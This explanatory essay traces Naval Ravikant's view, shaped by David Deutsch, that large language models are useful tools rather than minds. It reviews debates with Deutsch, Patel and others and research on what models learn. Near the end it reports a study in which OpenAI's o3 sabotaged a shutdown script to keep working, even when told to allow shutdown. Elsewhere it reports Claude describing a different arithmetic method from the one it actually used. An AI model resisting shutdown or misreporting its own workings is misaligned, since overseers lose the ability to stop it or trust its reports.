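# Naval Ravikant's skepticism that large language models amount to general intelligence

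## Who Ravikant is and the theory of mind he starts from

Naval Ravikant is an Indian-born American entrepreneur and investor who argues that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are powerful tools but not minds. He moved from New Delhi to New York at nine, studied computer science and economics at Dartmouth, and in 2010 co-founded AngelList, a platform that connects startups with investors. According to Farnam Street's *Naval Ravikant*, he has invested in more than 100 companies, including Uber and Twitter. He talks about AI mostly on his own podcast, either with Babak Nivi, his AngelList co-founder, or with Brett Hall, who also runs a podcast on the ideas of the physicist David Deutsch. His current company is Impossible. He is building a difficult project from scratch there, according to Video Highlight's *On Artificial Intelligence*, a summary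 of a conversation with Nivi. His documented business ties to AI are those of a startup investor. AngelList does better when startups do, and Airchat, a voice-based social app he co-founded in 2023, used AI to transcribe speech. He therefore gains if AI is useful, but whether it is also a mind makes no obvious difference to his returns, so his finances neither explain nor discredit his skepticism.

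### What he thought in 2019

On June 4, 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Ravikant told the podcaster Joe Rogan that general AI would not arrive "in our lifetimes", according to Sonix's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* of the episode. He said the systems of the day used a lot of data to recognize patterns in closed, finite problems, and he saw nothing in them approaching creative thought. Rogan brought up Go, the board game at which a program had recently beaten the best human players. Ravikant admitted that this had given him a little pause, but he said Go was still an artificial, bounded game and skill at it would not carry over to writing great poetry. He called creativity "the last frontier" and said automation would eventually take over all work that didn't require it. He also said that an AI able to program as well as people would be one that "just took over the world".

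Most of his other reasons came from biology. He said that nobody knew how the brain works or had modeled even an amoeba. AI researchers treated a neuron as an on-off switch and ignored the machinery inside the cell, which he thought was computing too. He estimated that a near-perfect simulation of one cell was 50 years away at the pace of Moore's law (the trend of steadily denser computer chips), and that a brain made of such cells was probably 100 years away. He even doubted that general intelligence exists, since every intelligence develops within some environment and gets its feedback from it.

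LLMs have weakened the biological argument, since nobody simulated a cell to build them and a single LLM writes verse, computer code and translations. The argument also fits poorly with the theory Ravikant later took up, in which only the program matters, not the material that runs it. In his interview *David Deutsch* (February 11, 2023), he told Deutsch that he was still reading the same two of Deutsch's books after two years and always carried one of them with him. That would date his close study of them to about 2021, so his skepticism probably came first and Deutsch gave it a better foundation.

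### How an LLM learns, and what "general" means

An LLM starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set to random values. Engineers feed it text from books, websites and code, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the token that follows a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. The weights come to hold whatever helps with prediction, without anyone writing grammar or chemistry into the network.

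The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. So people compare or rate its answers, and a second round of training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers now usually add training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems or programs that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and this training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, so the model is no longer just imitating human text.

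Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Narrow AI, by contrast, is limited to particular tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the example of Deep Blue, a program that outplayed people at chess and could do nothing else. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker distrusts the idea of AGI. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he described intelligence as a gadget that solves certain problems in certain environments, and he saw little reason to want one system for everything.

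Deutsch means something else by AGI: a machine that can create explanations, and is therefore a person. He told Pinker that such machines would have rights and that making them compute for us would be slavery. A machine might do every job on a list of human occupations without meeting Deutsch's definition, which a slow and ignorant machine would meet if it could create explanations. Ravikant leans towards Deutsch's definition. In the 2023 interview, he said the criterion he gives friends in Silicon Valley is whether a system can "creatively form good explanations" of new things around it.

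### Universal explainers

Deutsch works at Oxford and helped found the theory of quantum computing. His account of the mind, set out in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, starts from how knowledge grows. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people have to guess at explanations, which data can then eliminate. He rejects the usual view that a general law emerges once people have observed something often enough. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that science consists of seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, and then criticizing and testing the guesses.

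Deutsch gave Darwin as one example in *The Deutsch Files I*, an interview that Ravikant and Hall recorded after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He pointed out that the words "natural" and "selection" existed before Darwin, who gave them a new meaning. After that, a paragraph could state the answer to a problem that had stood for millennia. Deutsch said that nobody could have found *On the Origin of Species* by searching the space of all possible books, even though it exists in that space.

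Biological evolution also creates knowledge, but it has no foresight, and every step has to produce an organism that can survive. Deutsch gave Ravikant the example of the bombardier beetle, which squirts boiling water at its enemies. Squirting cold water already helps a little and warm water helps more, so natural selection could reach boiling water gradually. No species ever evolved the ability to make a campfire, because a partly made campfire is useless. A person can picture the finished fire and work toward it through steps that would be useless on their own.

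Deutsch then argues that people are universal explainers, beings that can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his line that there can be "only one type of person". He draws support from computer science. A universal Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealized computer, can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch extended this result to physics. He told Walker he had proved that a universal quantum computer can perform every computation a physical object can, and that Turing's machine can compute the same classical functions. A brain is a physical object, so some program must exist that would make an ordinary computer do what a brain does.

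The theory does not rule out thinking machines. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch wrote that AGI "must be possible", but that the field had made no progress in six decades. He blamed a misunderstanding of the ability that sets brains apart. In a passage quoted in *Creative blocks*, he wrote that this ability differs in kind from everything else programs do, and that programmers cannot specify it as they specify other functions.

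In Deutsch's view, universality of this kind does not come in degrees, and he told Ravikant and Hall that he did not believe in levels of personhood "in any serious sense". Any early humans with poor memories or very slow thoughts would have been people with a handicap. If that is right, a better chatbot need not be any closer to a mind. In the 2023 interview, Deutsch said that AI was, if anything, improving in the opposite direction, because a better chess engine examines fewer possibilities per move, while an AGI would examine possibilities that nobody had foreseen. He used ChatGPT many times a day but found no understanding in it.

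This is the weakest step in the theory. A sharp threshold can still be approached gradually, as when water warms toward its boiling point. Deutsch guesses that explanatory universality arose once, perhaps in *Homo erectus*. If so, natural selection reached it by small steps, each useful for something else, without foresight or a definition of creativity. Deutsch objects that nobody will program a function they cannot specify, but training an LLM doesn't require engineers to specify the function. They specify an error to reduce, and a search finds the weights.

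Training on checkable tasks looks a little like conjecture and criticism, since the model makes attempts and a checker rejects the failures. But Deutsch said, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and in this kind of training people choose both the problems and the standard of success. Whether such a search could still arrive at creativity by accident is an open question that the theory of Turing machines doesn't settle.

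### Could a machine understand what people cannot?

In *The Deutsch Files I*, Ravikant said AI researchers in Silicon Valley were telling him that AGI would arrive in five to ten years, and a superintelligence that keeps improving itself five to ten years after that. Deutsch replied that there is no such thing as superintelligence, because one could translate any of its thoughts into elementary computing steps and build those back up into an explanation a person can follow.

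Deutsch gave the longer version in January 2022, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*. He argues that the brain is already a universal computer, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some ideas are beyond human minds at any speed, and that extraterrestrials might grasp ideas beyond quantum mechanics, just as we grasp ideas that apes cannot. Deutsch replies that any special organ for such ideas would itself be a computer, so an artificial device could do its job, and a surgeon could connect the device to a human brain. He told Ravikant that believing in a more powerful way of creating knowledge than ours is like believing in the supernatural.

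The argument proves less than it seems to, because Turing's result guarantees only that a person can carry out the steps of any program. A patient child with pencil and paper could do that and understand nothing. The claim that a human mind could always come to understand what the steps amount to is a further conjecture, though perhaps a good one.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) likens Deutsch's position to calling all universal computers equally capable, when they differ enormously in speed and memory. That is not quite fair to Deutsch, who explicitly makes an exception for speed and memory, but the exception is huge. A mind that worked exactly like a human one but ran a million times faster would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds and a fifty-year career in under half an hour. People might follow its results afterwards, as a student follows a proof she could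 never have found, but they would not keep up. Deutsch's remedy is to augment people, but Patel doubted that anyone can expand a brain arbitrarily or easily.

In Walker's dialogue, Pinker gave a better reason to expect limits on how fast such a machine could progress. He said that much knowledge has to come from observing events that can't be sped up, as in a clinical trial, and Deutsch agreed that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. This limit applies to medicine and most of physics, but it slows work in mathematics or software much less, because the experiment there is itself a computation.

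The remaining claim is about what people can ultimately understand. If Deutsch is right, people could, with enough time and memory, come to understand anything a machine will ever know. Machines could still be superintelligent in the weaker sense of being far faster and more skilled than people.

### Patel's objections

In his essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, published on January 17, 2022, Patel argued that the theory cannot explain clever animals or unintelligent people. He raised both cases with Deutsch when they spoke.

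Patel said that about a fifth to a quarter of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and cannot do things like total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that these people could in principle have invented quantum computing. He argued that a shortfall that common had to lie in their software, meaning the ideas and interests they had acquired, and not in their brains. He compared them to Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but never will because he doesn't want it enough to learn it.

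Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the cause could be something nobody has measured, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, which might depend on a trait the twins share. Patel pointed out that separate sets of adoptive parents would all have to respond, without knowing it, to a trait that no researcher has found. Patel's argument is stronger, because an unnamed cause that could account for any correlation is the sort of explanation Deutsch tells other people to reject.

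Patel'squalm counts against the stronger view, which Hall defends, that everyone has an equal capacity to learn. It is less clear that his criticism undermines universality. Chartable's *Episode 53*, the notes to a podcast about the dispute, raises the question of whether proof that some people learn faster would refute universality. Strictly, it would not, since two people can learn at very different speeds and eventually learn the same things. According to Chartable's *Episode 54*, Patel concedes that his own alternative, which attributes intelligence to hardware and scale, has problems.

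The argument about animals bears more directly on LLMs. A cat climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door, though it has never seen another cat do so. Patel considered this a limited kind of creativity because the cat made a conjecture and tested it. Deutsch attributed the behavior to the cat's genes. He argued that an inherited program lets a wolf chase a rabbit through a pattern of trees it has never encountered, but the wolf cannot tell a story about the hunt.

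Patel's view implies that creativity comes in degrees and that an LLM may have some. Deutsch's view implies that new behavior alone doesn't prove creativity in a cat or an LLM, because a sufficiently good program could have produced it. Since this rules out a lot of evidence against his theory, he has to name something that no such program could do. He gave Patel one example, the idea that a smartphone would be good to have when most people think it won't work. He said an AGI could come up with that, "but no AI could."

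## From ChatGPT's release to 2025: a useful tool without understanding

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Ravikant soon discussed it as a product that might disrupt an industry. He wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had the potential to challenge an "implicit assumption" of Google's. Benzinga's *Naval Ravikant Says OpenAI May Prove Google Wrong* linked the post to the question of whether people would pay $20 for better search. In March 2023, Ravikant and Deutsch discussed on a podcast whether such a product could also be a mind.

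### March 2023: AI as the opposite of AGI

The author Tim Ferriss published this episode of his podcast on his website on March 23 (tim.blog, 2023). Ravikant asked Deutsch whether runaway, self-improving AGI had arrived and whether people needed to align it with their beliefs. He doubted people could agree on what those beliefs were.

According to the transcript Ferriss published, Deutsch thought nobody was anywhere near AGI and called AI "in many ways the opposite" of it. He extended his earlier point about chess engines to chatbots, which engineers improve by cutting out replies that are wrong, irrelevant or politically incorrect. He estimated that there are a trillion ways of being wrong for every way of being right. He said one could show mathematically that a perfect AGI could produce any output, including none at all, since a person may refuse to answer.

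Ravikant restated this as Deutsch's view: a system that has to solve a specific problem is not free to be creative, so it is only a "narrow constrained automaton". Near the end of the episode, speaking for himself, he said he would rather have a disobedient child than an obedient or educated one, because disobedience lets people come up with new ideas, and this creativity separates them from robots.

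The condition about outputs is too easy to meet. An LLM gives every token some probability at every step, so it could in principle produce any text, including an empty reply. The same is true of a machine that types letters at random. Deutsch also admitted that an AGI would have to discard possibilities all the time, because it would reject bad explanations. In his view, an AGI differs because it could revise the standards by which it rejects them. Many chess players would rather have a good game than win, but a chess program never changes its goal in that way. This is a better argument, although it concerns goals more than the range of text a machine can produce.

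Deutsch added that an AGI probably wouldn't need much computing power. He thought it would need a new philosophical theory of what the program is supposed to do. Many AI researchers were relying on more computing power to reach AGI, and Ravikant later presented their argument to Deutsch.

### The exchange in *The Deutsch Files I*

Ravikant and Hall interviewed Deutsch for three episodes called *The Deutsch Files*, which Podverse dates to January 11, January 26 and February 17, 2024. In the first episode, Deutsch said that he had seen only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and that GPT-4 was a little better. Ravikant did not name a version.

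Deutsch had expected to wait decades for a chatbot that good, but he didn't think it had crossed any threshold. He compared the jump in quality to the improved acceleration a driver gets by switching to an electric car. To show what was missing, he described asking for a photorealistic picture of Socrates sitting with the young Plato and other friends. The first version was in black and white, with Socrates on a sort of throne. Deutsch asked for Socrates to sit level with the others and for Plato to be taller, with a wrestler's build. Plato came back bare-chested, and three or four more prompts failed to change that. Deutsch said that even the worst human artist understands a request to change this to that.

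The example is weaker than it sounds. A separate image generator, DALL-E, drew the pictures from ChatGPT's instructions, so the error may not have come from the language model.

Ravikant then raised two objections he attributed to others. The first was that a model given more computing power stops memorizing sums and forms an internal circuit, or general procedure, for addition. It can then add two-digit numbers, and later three-digit ones, although nobody programmed the jump. The second was that a model with video and a sense of touch, placed in a robot, might come to understand context. He said babies also seem to pick things up from their surroundings, so perhaps the machine would be learning the same way, with more data.

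Deutsch said this was "precisely not how human babies learn", because people pick up the meaning of things. He compared the model to students who do many practice tests and get a feel for what math tests are like without learning any math. He thought the model was not learning to carry out an algorithm, and certainly not working out four-digit sums from three-digit ones. Practice would help less and less as the numbers grew, because long multiplications rarely come up. He said the model could give an encyclopedia definition of multiplication, but would not then multiply unless someone explained what to do in a different way.

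His answer to the first objection is a factual claim, which researchers can check by looking inside a model. The remark about definitions is weaker evidence, because many people who can define long division need a reminder of the steps. Hall gave a fuller reply about robots a little later, asking who would prompt such a machine and how it would know which data mattered. This reminded Deutsch of a lecture in which Popper told his audience to observe and then waited, to show that nobody can observe without some idea of what to look for.

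Deutsch also said what would change his mind: "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong." The conjecture, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. He predicted that the models would not prove it "or anything like it", though they might do amazing things while trying. He didn't specify whether a proof would refute only the claim he had just made, that the models don't understand arithmetic, or also his broader view that they are no step towards AGI. Ravikant didn't comment on the test.

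It seems to conflict with Deutsch's earlier statement to Ferriss that nobody can test for AGI by behavior because an AGI might refuse to cooperate. The two positions are compatible if a sufficiently creative success could show that a machine has a mind, even though a refusal or a failure would not show that it lacks one.

### Extrapolation, synthesis and drudgery

Ravikant's own complaint in that episode was that ChatGPT, when writing on subjects he knew well, added words without adding information. He said that when he asked it for a summary, it "drops the wrong things and keeps the wrong things". He concluded that it was better at extrapolation than at synthesis. Extrapolation, as he used the word, meant stretching a small amount of material to a required length, as a columnist does with 2,500 words to fill or a student with a midterm paper. Synthesis meant reducing material to its core,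 which he thought requires understanding because one has to know what is superfluous.

Two years later he was using AI for something close to synthesis. In *A Motorcycle for the Mind*, an episode of his podcast from February 19, 2026, he called AI the most patient of tutors and said that "for the first time, nothing is beyond me". He had it explain difficult concepts and newly published papers, with diagrams and analogies, until he understood them at the simplest level. Explaining a paper that way requires deciding what to leave out, so his experience with newer models is evidence that the complaint doesn't describe a permanent limit.

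He has not withdrawn it, however, and the two cases aren't fully comparable. In the earlier episode he was judging summaries of subjects he already knew, so he could notice omissions that a learner would usually miss. He also said in 2026 that he ran almost all his questions through four AIs and checked the answers against one another, which would catch false statements more reliably than omissions.

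Deutsch had replied in 2024 that much of what people do isn't creative and that the less time they spend on it, the better. Ravikant agreed that AI would free people to be creative. He called it "a tool for removing drudgery" and said it was not an AGI. Such a tool could still have very large economic effects, since much paid work is drudgery in this sense.

### Creativity and the search through ideas

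Ravikant rejects the popular idea, which he associates with Steve Jobs, that creativity is just mixing existing things. In *The Deutsch Files III* (February 17, 2024), he said that true creativity doesn't come from observation, induction or any algorithm people yet know how to run. When he had made the point on Airchat the day before, someone had asked for examples, and he wanted everyday ones from Deutsch to put the idea of recombination to rest "once and for all".

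Deutsch said that the claim "creativity is just mixing" was false only in the word "just." He said an architect combines earlier ideas, but if that were all, a skyscraper would contain nothing that wasn't already there when our ancestors were banging rocks together. Ravikant, arguing the other side, said people might have got from rocks to skyscrapers through many small recombinations, starting with shaped stones and simple tools. Deutsch replied that evolution also needs selection, and that a pterodactyl's ability to fly did not exist in dinosaurs or anything earlier before it evolved.

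The pterodactyl is a good counterexample to the idea that nothing is ever new. But it also shows that a process without understanding can produce something new, so we cannot tell from novelty alone whether an LLM understands anything.

Ravikant describes creativity as a kind of search. In the first episode he said, admitting that he found it hard to articulate, that people immediately eliminate large swaths of possible conjectures and then make a narrow, risky leap through "an almost infinite search space". In the third episode he asked Deutsch whether people narrow the space faster than evolution does, perhaps because they can discard bad guesses in their heads without trying them out. Deutsch said that human guesses are explanatory as well as faster, so they can jump across gaps that evolution cannot. An engineer who wonders whether wings could be made of paper can reject the idea without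 building the plane. Ravikant took this to mean that people can connect any two ideas, which is rather close to the idea of creativity as mixing that he had set out to refute, though his account adds the choice of which connections are worth making.

There are 27³⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill a page of 3,000 characters using the 26 letters and a space, or about 10⁴²⁹⁴. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could try the pages one at a time. But nearly all of them are gibberish, and a program that predicts English well can ignore those. If it has one bit of uncertainty left per character, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely characters instead of 27, then 2³⁰⁰⁰ plausible pages remain, or about 10⁹⁰³. The program has eliminated all but one page in 10³³⁹¹ without examining any individually.

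LLMs therefore narrow enormous search spaces too, so Ravikant can't use that ability to distinguish people from machines. But 10⁹⁰³ pages are still far too many to search, and most would be fluent English that is false or says nothing new. The dispute is over whether a model can keep narrowing the space towards ideas that are both new and true.

Ravikant asked Deutsch whether a machine could at least achieve "social creativity" by combining words in every grammatical way, though he said he could already see the flaw in his argument. Deutsch replied that the machine would also have to define new words or give existing words new meanings, as Darwin had. He guessed that if ChatGPT were given the first sentence of a page by Darwin and told to imitate a 19th-century scientist, it would write a page of good, meaningful English. But he thought the page would not "say a single thing more than that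 first sentence".

That is a reasonable prediction for a model that only imitates text, because such a model favors what people would probably have written, and in 1850 almost nobody would have written Darwin's page. But training on tasks whose answers can be checked can take a model beyond imitation. In math and programming, it can learn to narrow its search toward correct answers that nobody has written down. No comparable check exists for a new theory of how species arise, so Ravikant's claim is more plausible for theories like Darwin's than for theorems and code.

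Deutsch also said that a bold conjecture usually fails, but that a person knows how to use the failure to make a better one, and existing systems did not. By February 2026, Ravikant was saying that coding agents, LLMs that carry out long programming jobs by themselves, could build their own tests and try out an app as they wrote it. Testing a program against a specification is a modest kind of criticism, but it uses failure in a way that Deutsch had said was missing.

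### Programmers and entrepreneurs

Niklas Anzinger also interviewed Ravikant at a conference in Vitalia City in 2024, which *Naval Ravikant's Most Popular Talks in 2024* lists among his talks on AI. According to a paraphrase in RoboNuggets' *Naval Ravikant's 9 Insights about AI*, he thought the AI of the time was clearly not AGI. He saw the breakthrough as computers learning human language, after decades of people having to learn computer languages. In this view, AI is a better way to operate a computer, and its value depends on what the user wants done.

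He applied the same reasoning to jobs. In a post that Nivi said in February 2026 was over a year old, he wrote that AI would not replace programmers but would help them "to replace everyone else". Someone objected that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says AI writes code. *AI Can Build Apps Like Calculators Can Do Math* quotes Ravikant's reply: "Calculators can do math per CEO of Texas Instruments." Texas Instruments makes calculators, which did not make their users unnecessary.

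In *A Motorcycle for the Mind*, Ravikant said that a programmer with a fleet of AIs was perhaps five to ten times as productive as before, and that programmers can fix an AI's mistakes because they know what goes on underneath the code. In 2019 he had told Rogan that an AI able to program as well as people would have taken over the world. In the later post, he instead treated AI that writes code as extra power for its users.

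The post's conclusion doesn't follow from the view that LLMs are tools alone. If each programmer produces five times as much, fewer programmers are needed unless demand for software also grows fivefold. Ravikant expects demand to grow because people will build apps for niches that could never have paid for an engineer's time. He may be right, but this is a forecast about markets, and showing that LLMs don't understand anything wouldn't make it more certain.

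On February 9, 2025, he posted, "No entrepreneur is worried about an AI taking their job." He later called the post glib and explained that being an entrepreneur is the opposite of having a job. An employee fills a role that someone else has defined, and an AI might fill it instead. An entrepreneur has chosen a very difficult problem and welcomes anything that helps solve it. The same month, he said on the *All-In* podcast that he would rather his children had agency than turned out as he wanted, according to Speak AI's *JD Vance's AI Speech, Techno-Optimists vs Doomers, Tariffs, AI Court Cases*, a machine transcript. By agency he meant controlling one's life and making one's own decisions, which he also values in entrepreneurs.

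This argument depends very little on whether LLMs are creative. A system that understood a market perfectly and wanted nothing from it would still help its owner. It would also help the owner's competitors, and Ravikant's later remarks undercut the post on this point. In February 2026, he predicted that AI would destroy software companies of five to twenty people, because customers could build the product themselves or the leading app could absorb it. That gives the entrepreneurs who founded those companies good reason to worry.

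## 2026: compression, agency and what he says models lack

By February 2026, Ravikant had accepted a version of the objection he once put to Deutsch, that a model under the right pressure stops memorizing and learns a general procedure. In *A Motorcycle for the Mind* he said there was "some evidence that these AIs actually learn". He still thought they lacked several things that people have, and much of his skepticism now rested on this.

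### Training as a search for a program

Ravikant describes training a model as a search for a program, whereas in ordinary programming an engineer spells out every step. Engineers choose a structure and supply data, and the training procedure looks for a program that can produce more of the same kind of data. He compared this to a giant pachinko machine, the Japanese game in which balls drop through a field of pins. He thinks programs found this way suit problems where a fuzzy answer will do, such as drawing a cat.

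This description is accurate, but it undercuts both his later remark about creativity, "If you can't define it, you can't program it", and Deutsch's version of that argument, because nobody has precisely defined a cat either.

He used circles to show why the search sometimes finds a general rule. An AI given five circles can memorize their sizes and thicknesses, but if it is given 50,000, or 5 billion, and has very few weights to store them in, it does better to work out how to draw a circle.

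Suppose each image is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, every one black or white. An image then takes 10,000 bits, and five take 50,000. A small network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each holds 160,000 bits, so it has room for all five, pixel by pixel. Fifty thousand images take 500 million bits, over 3,000 times what the network holds. The only way to reproduce them accurately is to use what they have in common, which is that a pixel at (*x*, *y*) is black when

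|√((*x* − *a*)² + (*y* − *b*)²) − *r*| ≤ *t*/2,

where (*a*, *b*) is the center, *r* the radius and *t* the thickness of the line. Four numbers now describe the whole image. At 7 bits each, enough for 128 values, they take 28 bits. Even so, descriptions of all 50,000 circles would come to 1.4 million bits, so the network cannot keep a list of the circles it has seen. It can keep the rule, and the rule will also draw circles that were never in the data.

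Ravikant said the AI would be better off "figuring out pi", but the formula for drawing a circle doesn't include π, which is needed only to calculate the circumference or area. A network could therefore draw perfect circles without learning π. Limited space also doesn't guarantee that the network will learn a general rule. If every circle in the data has a radius under 40 pixels, a shortcut that fails at 45 pixels can reduce the error just as much as a general rule.

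Real LLMs are under the same pressure, though less of it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, over 70 times the size of the weights. LLMs have room to memorize passages that recur often, and they do recite famous speeches, but they can't retain most of the text.

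### What researchers found inside

Deutsch had said that models were not learning to carry out an algorithm when they did sums. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested the general idea on a small network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. The network first memorized those sums and failed on the rest, but much later in training it began to get the rest right too. The researchers examined its internal workings and found that it turned each number into a rotation and combined the rotations, much like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock. They had penalized large weights during training, so a shared rule incurred a smaller penalty than thousands of memorized answers.

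That network only did addition, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines a commercial LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated roughly how big the answer was, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. The last-digit mechanism was also active in quite different text, such as a table of astronomical data where the model had to predict when a measurement ended. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

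In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several other LLMs use a messier method, doing arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb. Each rule is triggered by a pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and together the rules usually produce the right result.

So Deutsch was wrong if he meant that a model only learns what sums tend to look like. He was closer to the truth about the algorithm, since neither study of LLMs found a single procedure that works for numbers of any length. Ravikant's account allows for this, because he says developers patch such weaknesses with human feedback, tools and conventional code. For example, a model can pass a long multiplication to a calculator, as most adults do.

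### Is compression intelligence?

Some people go further than Ravikant. The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot, said "Compression is intelligence" in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026) and linked to the Hutter Prize, which pays people for compressing a fixed extract of Wikipedia.

The idea rests on a link between compression and prediction. If a program gives the next token a probability *p*, an encoder can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. Training reduces this same quantity, measured in different units, so every improvement in prediction makes the compressed file shorter. Being able to add helps a program predict the end of a line of arithmetic, and knowing who committed the crime helps it predict the last page of a detective story. According to this view, compressing Wikipedia beyond a certain point would require a program that understood it.

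Deutsch's followers reasonably object that compression measures how well a program captures regularities in data already collected, and leaves out the choice of what to investigate. Two theories with the same predictions also compress the data almost equally well, even if only one explains anything. The usual reply is that the better explanation also tends to be shorter, as Kepler's ellipses needed fewer arbitrary numbers than the circles upon circles they replaced. Ravikant takes a middle position, that compression gives models real abstractions but something is still missing.

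### The gaps he listed

Ravikant expected one gap to shrink. In February he said that engineers still had to write code by hand when it had to run very fast or on new kinds of hardware, because models had been trained on too few examples. He said this would last until there were more examples or the models reasoned better. On November 30, 2026, Hotz, who writes that sort of code for a living, reported that Google's Gemini Neon was the first model to beat him at writing kernels, the small, heavily tuned programs that run on graphics chips. Hotz had earlier expected progress to level off, on the theory that mediocre data makes a mediocre model, and he now called that "dumb".

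Ravikant also claimed deeper gaps between models and people. One was that people can learn from a single example and models can't. Taken literally, this was out of date by 2020, when Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it used the invented word correctly in a sentence about a game of tag. But learning within a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the word is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it in notes for the model to read next time.

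It can also be shallower than it looks. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Seth Aycock and colleagues, 2025) later found that most of the benefit in such tests came from the translated sentences, and that the explanations of grammar added little.

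Ravikant has a better case on the total amount of data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, while Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times that. The comparison isn't exact, because the child also learns from sight and touch. But even Hotz, who thinks AI has already overtaken him, agrees that brains learn from far less data.

#### Bodies and language

Ravikant said that people operate in physics, whereas models operate in "the compressed domain of language", which contains only what somebody has figured out and put into words. However, language models can now control robots. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, using a model built on one that had learned from images and text. Ravikant calls robotics a hard problem that is not close to solved. Requiring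 intelligence to operate in the physical world also fits badly with the theory of universal explainers, which he repeated in the same episode. If a person can model anything physically possible in their head, it is hard to see why a mind would need a body that can act on the world.

A body matters more for what a mind can get done. Max Hodak, whose company Science makes brain implants, expects AI to be smarter than people. But he told Ravikant in *The AI Industrial Revolution*, a Naval podcast episode from June 1, 2026, that "the software still needs hands". His company has its own factory for tiny mechanical and electronic parts because it couldn't buy what it needed.

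Ravikant softened his position on language over those months. In February he called it a very narrow subset of reality. In June he said there were still things outside it, such as physical interaction and feeling, "though language is a great compressor of a lot of it". Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already given some support to the milder version in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress small patches of photographs and recordings of speech. It shrank the patches to 43% of their original size and the speech to 16%, against 59% and 30% for the standard formats PNG and FLAC. Those figures leave out the size of the model itself, which would far exceed the savings, but they show that what a network learns from text can help it find patterns in data that nobody has described in words.

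#### Wanting something

Of the things Ravikant says models lack, he mentions desire most often. In February he said that an AI has no wants, survival instinct or drive to copy itself. He wouldn't call one quite alive unless it lived in "mortal fear of being turned off" and acted for its own reasons. Even then, he thought people would still dispute whether it was conscious, because nobody can look into another mind.

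Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested behavior of this kind in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). They gave OpenAI's o3 a set of simple math problems and warned it partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script to keep working. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 runs. It didn't need to feel fear to do this, because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks and a shutdown would have stopped it from finishing. Ravikant can fairly say that the model had no desire to live, but that makes little difference to anyone trying to switch it off.

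### "The only true test of intelligence"

In one of his more popular posts, Ravikant called getting what you want from life "the only true test of intelligence". He said in February that intelligence is poorly defined, and that the best evidence for the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests try to measure, is that it predicts how people's lives turn out, so he judges intelligence directly by that outcome. He thinks the test annoys some people with advanced degrees because they are unhappy, unhealthy or short of the money they want. He said an AI "fails it instantly" because it doesn't want anything.

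As a measure of ability, the test gives odd results even for people. Someone who wants a quiet life and a garden can pass easily, while a mathematician who spends forty years on a problem and dies without solving it fails. Luck also affects the result, though Ravikant thinks that small choices compound until the starting point hardly matters. A model with no wants can't be scored at all, whether it could cure every disease or couldn't add. The test therefore doesn't show what LLMs can do, though the post may be good advice about how to live.

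Ravikant seems to have noticed this, because he then offered a fairer version in which a person supplies the desire and the AI tries to fulfill it. He expected AIs to mostly fail here too, because people have to compete for most of what they want. He imagined that if every man on a date wore an earpiece through which an AI told him what to say, every woman would soon have one telling her what to ignore. Trading bots would likewise cancel each other out, and any remaining profit would go to the person with the human edge.

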